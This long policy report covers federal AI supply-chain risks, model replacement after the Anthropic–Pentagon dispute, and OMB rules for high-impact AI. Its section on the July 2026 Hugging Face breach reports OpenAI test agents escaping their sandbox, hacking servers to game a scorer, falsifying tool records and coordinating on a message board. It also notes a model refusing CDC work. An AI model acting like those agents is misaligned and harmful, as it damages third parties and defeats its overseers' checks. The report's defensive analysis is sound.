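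1. A company, university or volunteer uploads the model's files to Hugging Face. They include the *weights*, which are the numbers that training produced, along with settings and sometimes code.
2. A developer at the contractor types one command containing the model's name, and a software library downloads the files.
3. The contractor combines the model with many other software packages, most of them also from public sites, into a finished product.
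4. The agency reviews the product, installs it and later accepts updates.

An attacker could tamper with the model at any of these steps. Someone who steals the publisher's access token can replace the model on the hub, and the developer's next download will fetch the replacement unless the command specifies a version. An attacker could also publish a lookalike under a similar name, break into the contractor's systems, or slip a malicious change into an update. The contract probably names only the finished product, so the agency's reviewers may not know the model exists.

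A malicious download can do damage before the model processes any text. Outside code doesn't run by default, according to Hive Security, but an older file format called pickle can carry a program, and one optional setting lets a model's own code run. Newer formats prevent this kind of attack by storing only numbers, but those numbers can still contain a backdoor.

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, even though the platform scans for malware. The page showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, but Claw Times reports that most of the accounts behind the likes appeared to be automatically generated and that the download count may also have been inflated. A developer who chose a repository by its popularity could have downloaded the malware.

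### What the checks can detect

Agencies and contractors have four main ways to check a component. Two of them rely on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single number in a model changes its hash.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | The file has changed since someone recorded its hash | Tampering before that date |
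| Digital signature | The file came from someone who holds the publisher's key | A stolen key, or a bad file from the real publisher |
| Component inventory | Which systems contain a part that turns out to be unsafe | Whether a part is unsafe, and parts the supplier left out |
| Scanning | Known malware and suspicious code in model files | New malware, and backdoors in the weights |

A hash would have exposed one act of tampering in the July incident. OpenAI found that the agents had planted their own software in its internal package store under the name of a trusted item. A computer requesting the item by name would have received the agents' version, while one requesting a specific hash would have rejected it. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the planted software. The agents also stole a key that the store used to sign access credentials and used it to forge administrator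 credentials. The store accepted the forged credentials, whose valid signatures proved only that the signer had the key.

When Hugging Face announced the breach, an agency with a good inventory of its AI components could have listed every system containing a model from the hub, with the version and download date. Without one, it would have had to ask each contractor, and some contractors would have had to ask their own suppliers.

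### The July 2026 breach

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models, running as agents, got out of the closed test environment and searched for material about the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might host.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
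| 8 | Agents in the test reach the internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials that allow changes to the users' content |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on a production server |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
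| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19–20 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

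Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, sharing discoveries on an improvised message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

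Hugging Face caught the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents probing OpenAI's internal network, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because some outside process shut them down.

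Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model that CAISI had tested for hijacking, and ran it on its own servers. Agencies could face the same problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a model they can run on their own servers vetted and ready before an incident. A US agency that doesn't want to rely on a Chinese model would have to find and test an alternative in advance.

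### Did the agents alter any models?

In its first announcement, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications. It made a stronger statement about its own published software, which it said it had "verified clean". In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

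On July 13, the agents changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and submitted the change as a draft for review. This was the closest they came to a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users. According to OpenAI, the draft was closed and the change never reached a release. If code from the repository goes into software that outsiders install, an approved change could have spread to contractors and from them to agencies.

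METR did not independently confirm that the models are intact. The investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise, and Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's own report. They did find that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out the test's answers within hours but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. One coordinating agent also hoped that Hugging Face's servers supplied the programs used in the test, so that the agents could swap in easier ones. Other agents found no such connection, and the coordinator seems to have dropped the idea.

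The agents may therefore have left the hosted models unchanged partly because changing them would not have helped. A spy with the same access would have had different priorities, and might not have needed the production servers, because the 14 exposed credentials already allowed changes to content in their owners' accounts.

The evidence against widespread tampering is still fairly good. Hugging Face has the best records, and OpenAI's account agrees with Hugging Face's, although both companies have an interest in reassuring customers. A contractor that recorded hashes of its models before July can check them by downloading the same versions again and comparing the hashes.

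OpenAI also identified other outsiders whose accounts or systems the agents had used, including a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of an unnamed service. It did not describe any of them as a federal agency.

### Developers' agents on federal websites

Other incidents did involve federal websites. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on September 25, 2026, reported a disclosure by OpenAI about its agents. The Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both publish large amounts of data, so "accessed" need not mean that the agents saw anything confidential. The attempt to hack the Education Department's website is more worrying, though the headline does not indicate that it succeeded.

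Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Axios did not identify the systems' owners, so it is unclear whether these cases involved a federal agency.

In all these disclosures, the agents belonged to the developers and were not ones that an agency had bought or deployed. Limiting the permissions of an agency's own agents would have made no difference, because these agents came from outside like any other visitor. Even an agency that uses no AI needs to protect its websites against them. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could all open paths for an accidental breach.

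Schneier, a security expert, asked why the government wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. He compared the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. He thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove intent, since OpenAI meant to run the test but not to break into another company.

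Agencies that buy OpenAI's models can learn from the Hugging Face attack, but the versions they get differ from those used in it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that is on sale, without its usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. An agency should check that the version it is buying includes those guardrails.

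Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agencies will also give agents impossible tasks, usually by accident. If Salas's file is missing, the assistant should be able to hand the case back to an examiner, and the agency should count that as a correct result. Otherwise the agency may reward an agent for looking in places it shouldn't.

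The agents also adopted one another's goals. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined it, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from other agents instead of an attacker. An agency that runs several agents together should treat messages between them as untrusted input.

### Langflow and other familiar flaws

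Many flaws in AI software are of a kind that security staff have dealt with for decades. Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Versions before 1.3.0 had a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. In May 2025, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used.

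The entry is good evidence of real attacks, but it doesn't identify the victims, so it doesn't show that anyone broke into a federal agency this way. The remedy was to install the new version and keep the server off the public internet. AI mostly makes the target more valuable. A server that runs agents may hold the passwords for every model and database they use, so a missing login check on a developer's tool could expose the benefits files in those databases.

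Much of the Hugging Face attack was also familiar. Once inside, the agents followed what Hugging Face called a "standard escalation shape". Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the attack to detection rules that its customers can already turn on. Elastic has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits Hugging Face's description. The speed of the attack and the number of agents working together were much more unusual.

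### Patching deadlines for agencies and vendors

On June 10, a month before the breach, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which told agencies to fix dangerous flaws faster. According to Inside Privacy, CISA linked the directive to AI's effects on security, which leave defenders with more known flaws to deal with and less time to fix each one before attackers use it.

The directive replaces two older ones and sets the urgency of a fix by four criteria, which Executive Gov lists:

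- whether the affected system is exposed to the public;
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue;
- whether an attacker can fully automate the attack;
- how much control a successful attacker would gain.

An unpatched Langflow server on the public internet would score badly on all four. Patching the same version on an isolated test machine would be less urgent, and the directive lets agencies defer lower-risk fixes. This is sensible because staff who treat every flaw as an emergency will take longer to reach the dangerous ones.

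Agencies had until August 7 to update their policies, and by December 7, 2026, they must start meeting the new repair deadlines, which give them only days to fix the most dangerous flaws. An older directive on the catalogue set deadlines too, but did not penalise agencies for missing them, according to SecurityWeek. The new directive covers civilian agencies and does not bind contractors directly. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems.

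FedRAMP is applying matching rules to the cloud services it certifies. It had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the deadline up to December 7, 2026. Vendors that aren't ready by then can keep their certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about it. After March 7, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of vendors that still aren't ready.

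Most services certified under the older system have relied on monthly scans, which FedRAMP now considers insufficient. If flaws appear at random times, a monthly scan finds them after about 15 days on average. Under the new rules, vendors must begin reducing the risk from the most serious internet-facing flaws within two or four days, depending on the possible damage. They must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise.

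Some vendors say they lack the resources to fix even a known, exploitable flaw that fast. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded at a conference two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. He said of any company that works this way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). He announced no new enforcement, but the March deadline gives his warning some force.

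The vendors' objection is reasonable, because a hurried update can break a service that an agency depends on, and small companies have few engineers to test it. Fast updates also leave little time for careful supply-chain checks, so a contractor that installs every new version within hours will install a malicious one just as quickly. FedRAMP partly addresses the objection by letting vendors reduce the danger first, for example by taking the affected part off the internet, and repair it properly later.

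The Hugging Face breach is a weak argument for faster patching because the agents got in through exposed credentials and flaws that nobody had reported, so there was no patch to install. Even a two-day patching deadline would have been too slow against agents that needed less than 13 hours to spread. The July 19 incident inside OpenAI is a better example, because agents took over a machine through a Linux flaw that was already public, and faster patching closes that kind of opening. To defend against unknown flaws, agencies and vendors have to detect intruders and limit what they can reach.

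### Planning for incidents caused by agents

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents that AI agents cause (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are voluntary, so an agency does not break any rule if it has no plan for such incidents.

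OpenAI's June 27 alert is a good argument for having a shutdown rule. The staff on duty saw agents probing the network and had to judge on the spot whether that justified stopping an expensive test. An agency could decide beforehand which behaviour requires a shutdown and who may order it, so that staff don't have to weigh a vague alert against a missed deadline during an incident. The rule will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, and somebody will have to finish its work.

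Investigators also need records that the agents can't change. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which agents had falsified the record of a tool's use. The falsifications were small experiments meant to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler ones. Hugging Face could compare the agents' logs with its own.

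OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same incident only when they compared stolen credentials. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly. But an agency that gets a model through a contractor may not be a Hugging Face customer, so it would hear of a problem only if the contractor knew the model was in the product and passed on the warning.

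## Losing a model that systems depend on: the order to stop using Claude

An agency's systems can also fail because the agency loses a model that works. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without limits. Nobody had attacked Claude, and the Pentagon had no earlier record of a supply chain risk from Anthropic. Court records show how fast individual agencies removed Claude, but little about how this affected their work.

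### Two limits on use

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute and draws on emails and memos from both sides.

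By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

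On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

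The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, the agency's main catalogue of products at pre-negotiated prices. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

### The government's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that a model is a "black box" and that a supplier that objects to some lawful missions might make the model fail on those missions. He also argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit.

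In later filings, the government dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version of Claude before delivering it. This argument is stronger because the Pentagon's ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger only the supplier knew.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking on a critical military role while reserving control over lawful uses, because this leaves the military unsure what it can rely on. Thayer, who works for the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government.

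### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for stating its limits openly. It refused to sign the contract and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, while a company planning sabotage would have reason to sign and keep quiet. Its limits existed only in the contract. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

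Officials also acted as if they trusted the company. Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude, which makes little sense if officials suspected it of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive security work. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

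The technical evidence favours Anthropic on shutdowns. The risk of a tampered update is real, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Anthropic's supposed motive set it apart. A security official can reasonably consider motive, but a supplier's agreement to "all lawful uses", which xAI gave for Grok, is not evidence of what its next update will contain.

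### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
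| Supply chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Broader, with no bad motive required |
| Latest known status | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth by denying it notice and a chance to respond. She read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. The California court also blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but it rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

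The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that § 4713 doesn't require one. The two courts can therefore both be right about what counts as a supply chain risk, but their rulings are hard to reconcile on retaliation, which Lin found and the D.C. Circuit rejected.

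Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Lin's findings about remote access don't fully answer this worry, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without any action by the supplier. Claude did this in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. An agency can find many such refusals by testing its own prompts before deployment, though it may miss rare ones.

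Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, and no later ruling appears to be public. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

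Civilian agencies can meanwhile use Claude again, and GSA announced new terms with Anthropic in October. But the designation stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. That goes further than the ruling requires, but a company may find it cheaper than proving that no Claude-written code got into its defence work. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty. CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

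### What ran on Claude, and how long agencies had

No public list shows every federal system that used Claude. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The health department had an enterprise version, and the VA had "Claude for Government". Anthropic was a subcontractor on at least one State Department contract.

Trump's order told agencies to stop "immediately" but gave six months to those "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon's chief information officer then set a limit of 180 days, which would have run out at the start of September. Civilian agencies moved much faster:

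- The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once.
- The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI.
- On March 2, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The last instruction suggests that the department didn't know which of its work relied on Claude. With a good inventory of AI components, it could have found out within minutes.

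The Pentagon's longer deadline is the best evidence that it depended on Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic called it contradictory to label the company a security risk and still require six more months of service from it. The government could fairly answer that removing a model from military systems overnight would itself be dangerous.

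Lin suspended the order on March 26, after four weeks, so the full effect of a permanent ban is unknown. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and "workflows thrown into disarray", but they supported Anthropic, and their quoted statement includes no figures. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the FDA. This may have been the contract for Elsa, which moved from Claude to Gemini, though the ruling doesn't name the product.

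It is also unclear how far the Pentagon got in dropping Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but the government argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The removals at civilian agencies are documented and the disruption is reported, but no public record describes a failed mission or a late payment.

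### Replacing the model behind one letter

Suppose the assistant that drafts Ruth Salas's letter runs on Claude, and the agency has to replace Claude. A programmer could connect the software to another company's model in an afternoon, but the agency would never have tested that model on this job.

The contractor wrote the standing instructions by watching what Claude did with them, and a new model may follow them differently. An instruction to "keep it short" might lead one model to cut the pleasantries and another to cut the paragraph on appeal rights. The new model may also fill in the connected tools' forms differently, for example by writing March 4 as 04/03 when the deadline tool reads the month first. The tool would then look up the deadline for April 3 and return a believable wrong answer.

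The security tests run on Claude don't apply to its replacement either. The 13 models in the hijacking competition differed widely in how easily they were hijacked, so switching models could greatly raise or lower the risk from a hidden instruction. The agency would also have to retune any filter it had set up to catch Claude's typical mistakes.

Staff habits are easy to overlook. The examiner may have learned that Claude gets deadlines right but confuses the names of dependants, so she checks the names. Suppose the agency tries both models on 400 old letters. Claude makes an error in 20 and the new model in only 16, but just 6 letters are on both lists. The new model therefore fails on 10 letters that Claude got right. If the examiner catches 80% of errors on the letters that also troubled Claude but only 40% of those on the other 10, the number of wrong letters that get past her is

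with Claude: 20 × 0.2 = 4

with the new model: 6 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 7.2

The agency bought a more accurate model but now mails nearly twice as many wrong letters. The gap should shrink as she learns the kinds of mistakes the new model tends to make, and the agency could speed this up by showing her the 10 letters.

Testing takes time, too. Suppose the old model made errors in 2% of letters and the new one makes them in 4%. In a test of 200 letters, there is nearly a 10% chance that the new model will make four errors or fewer and look as good as the old one. With 1,000 letters, the chance that it will make 20 errors or fewer, and so look as good, is below one in a thousand. Checking 1,000 letters at six minutes each takes 100 hours. An agency with 30 such assistants would need 3,000 hours, or about three people working for six months. The Pentagon's deadline would have left enough time for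 that, but an order to stop "immediately" leaves none.

### Silent updates and retired versions

An agency can face a milder form of this problem without any dispute. Suppliers often sell a model under both a dated version name and a general name that always points to the newest version. If the contractor chose the general name, the model that drafts Salas's letter can change overnight without anyone at the agency deciding to change it. The supplier can also change the standing instructions or filters around a model, and xAI's update of July 2025 showed how much new instructions alone can change a model's behavior.

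The Pentagon had better protection against untested changes to the model. According to the California court, a deployed Claude model can't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. A civilian agency that uses a model through a supplier's own service may not have that control.

Using a dated version of a model prevents silent changes until the supplier retires that version. The agency then has to replace the model, though it usually gets some notice and a successor from the same company. The successor may still need new prompts and tests. An agency can detect silent changes cheaply by running the same 100 test letters every night and comparing the results. It would still need someone with the time to investigate any shift, and the supplier might not be willing or able to bring the old version back.

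### Three remedies and what they cost

A shared platform with several suppliers helps most with casual use. When GSA removed Claude from USAi, an employee who used it to summarise reports could presumably switch to another model on the platform. A system built around Claude benefits much less from these alternatives unless the agency has already tested one for the job. Keeping a second model tested roughly doubles the testing, so it makes sense mainly where a week's interruption would do serious harm. The platform also makes agencies dependent on GSA, whose decision removed Claude for every agency on USAi at once.

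Contracts can require suppliers to give notice before changing or retiring a model, keep a dated version available for a year, and help the agency move to a replacement. Suppliers will charge for keeping old versions running, and an agency that keeps using one may miss security improvements, such as better resistance to hijacking.

These terms bind only the supplier, though, and Anthropic wanted to keep selling Claude. The President ordered agencies to stop using it, and no promise by Anthropic could have prevented that. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause is also a kind of continuity term, since it removes a supplier's contractual right to object to a mission. Because it insisted on this clause, the Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

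An agency can download an open-weight model, as anyone can, and run its own copy on government hardware. No supplier can then update, retire or withdraw that copy. But the agency has to buy the hardware, secure the software and build its own safeguards. If this cost a hypothetical $40,000 a month and a supplier charged 2 cents a letter, the agency would have to process two million letters a month to break even. It may also have to accept a less capable model, or a Chinese one that its security staff would have to vet.

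Government hardware would not have protected an agency from Trump's order either, because the order applied to Anthropic's technology wherever it ran. Anthropic already could not access the Pentagon's own copies of Claude, and the department still had to plan their removal. An open-weight model is more useful as a backup from a different developer. It might write plainer letters than Claude, but the agency could switch to it the same day if it had already tested the model on letters like Salas's.

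## Federal safeguards in practice: the rules for high-impact AI

An agency that replaces Claude in a hurry may still have to assess the new model before using it. Two memos that OMB issued on April 3, 2025 set the main rules for AI outside national security systems. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply M-25-21's safeguards to high-impact AI. Most of the evidence since then concerns whether agencies completed the paperwork, and very little shows whether the safeguards stopped any errors.

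### The "principal basis" test

Under OMB memo M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Because OMB wrote "a" and not "the", an AI output can qualify even if an official also relies on other evidence. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But in a footnote to M-25-22, issued the same day, OMB described the test more narrowly as "the primary basis". A purchasing officer who read only M-25-22 could leave out systems that M-25-21 covers.

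OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions in 15 categories. These include deciding whether someone stays eligible for benefits, detecting benefits fraud, screening job applicants, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The agency must also publish a summary.

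Software that follows only rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the memo. If ICE sorted its recruits with a keyword filter, the tool was therefore exempt. A language model doing the same job would probably have been presumed high-impact, even though the recruits would have taken the wrong course in either case.

The high-impact rules also do little to prevent leaks, because they apply to decisions based on AI output. No decision was based on AI output when the head of CISA uploaded files to ChatGPT, or when researchers extracted data through Copilot. The rules exempt national security systems, so other policies govern the Pentagon's classified use of AI.

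### Seven required practices

High-impact uses need seven safeguards. The right-hand column applies them to the invented assistant that drafts Ruth Salas's letter.

| Practice | What OMB requires | What the benefits agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect real conditions, if necessary by querying a vendor's closed model and studying its answers | Run several hundred old letters with known answers |
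| Impact assessment | A record of the purpose, data quality, costs, effects on rights, and benefits compared with the existing process | Compare the assistant's errors with those in letters that examiners write alone |
| Monitoring | Checks for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Repeat the test letters after every model update |
| Training | Periodic training and assessment on the specific system | Show examiners the mistakes this model tends to make |
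| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the risk, with a fail-safe where practicable | Have an examiner sign, and block the assistant from changing payments |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Let Salas ask a person to recheck the $212 reduction |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Print a contact for reporting errors on the letter |

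Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk, which gives an auditor someone to question. But OMB sets no minimum accuracy, so an agency can complete all seven practices and still accept a high error rate. In the government's hijacking tests, testers wrote new attacks for each model, but the memo doesn't require this.

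### Deadlines, exceptions and barriers

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. They must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People affected by a pilot should be able to opt out when possible. OMB doesn't define "limited", so an agency could keep a convenient system in its pilot phase for a long time.

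A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

These conditions partly address criticism of the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2026 directive, which lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement. A DHS waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so waiving any of the seven practices should still require OMB's written finding and annual renewal. The directive's other requirements don't have this protection. Wilkinson also reports that the chief privacy officer no longer has to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, only that it complies with them.

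In the same memo, OMB tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to publish strategies for using more AI. It also says they should let trained, accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risks, and should streamline approvals for similar uses. Agencies can follow these instructions and still apply the seven practices, because the practices cover only high-impact uses. But the instructions encourage quick deployment, which gives officials a good reason to decide that a system is not high-impact.

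In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, encouraged agencies to use that exemption more. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, reports OPM's view that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. OPM argued that this review gives the decision its own justification, and that a human's presence alone doesn't exempt the system. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

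OPM's reasoning is sound only if the review really is independent. An official who reads an AI summary of 80 applications and opens only the three it recommends has not reviewed the other 77.

### What agencies must ask of vendors

M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to options that agencies exercise from that date to extend older contracts. The first OneGov deals for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok came before that date, so the memo probably affects them only through renewals and new agreements.

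Agencies must test a proposed system before awarding a contract, as far as practicable. The contract must let them keep testing it afterwards, using data that the vendor can't see. This addresses the problem at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which could not require more tests of its planning tool once it had awarded the contract. Contracts must also permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without its consent. To make it easier to change vendors, contracts must include protections such as data portability, help with the handover and transparent pricing.

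OMB is less strict about updates. It "encourages" agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before installing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new AI features. These optional terms would help most against unannounced model changes. The memo exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests spelling, though it probably covers software used mainly for its AI.

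GSA added its own contract clause around the start of October 2026, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had cut most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. The clause also clarifies which information about the government's use of AI a vendor must protect, including conclusions that no single record would support.

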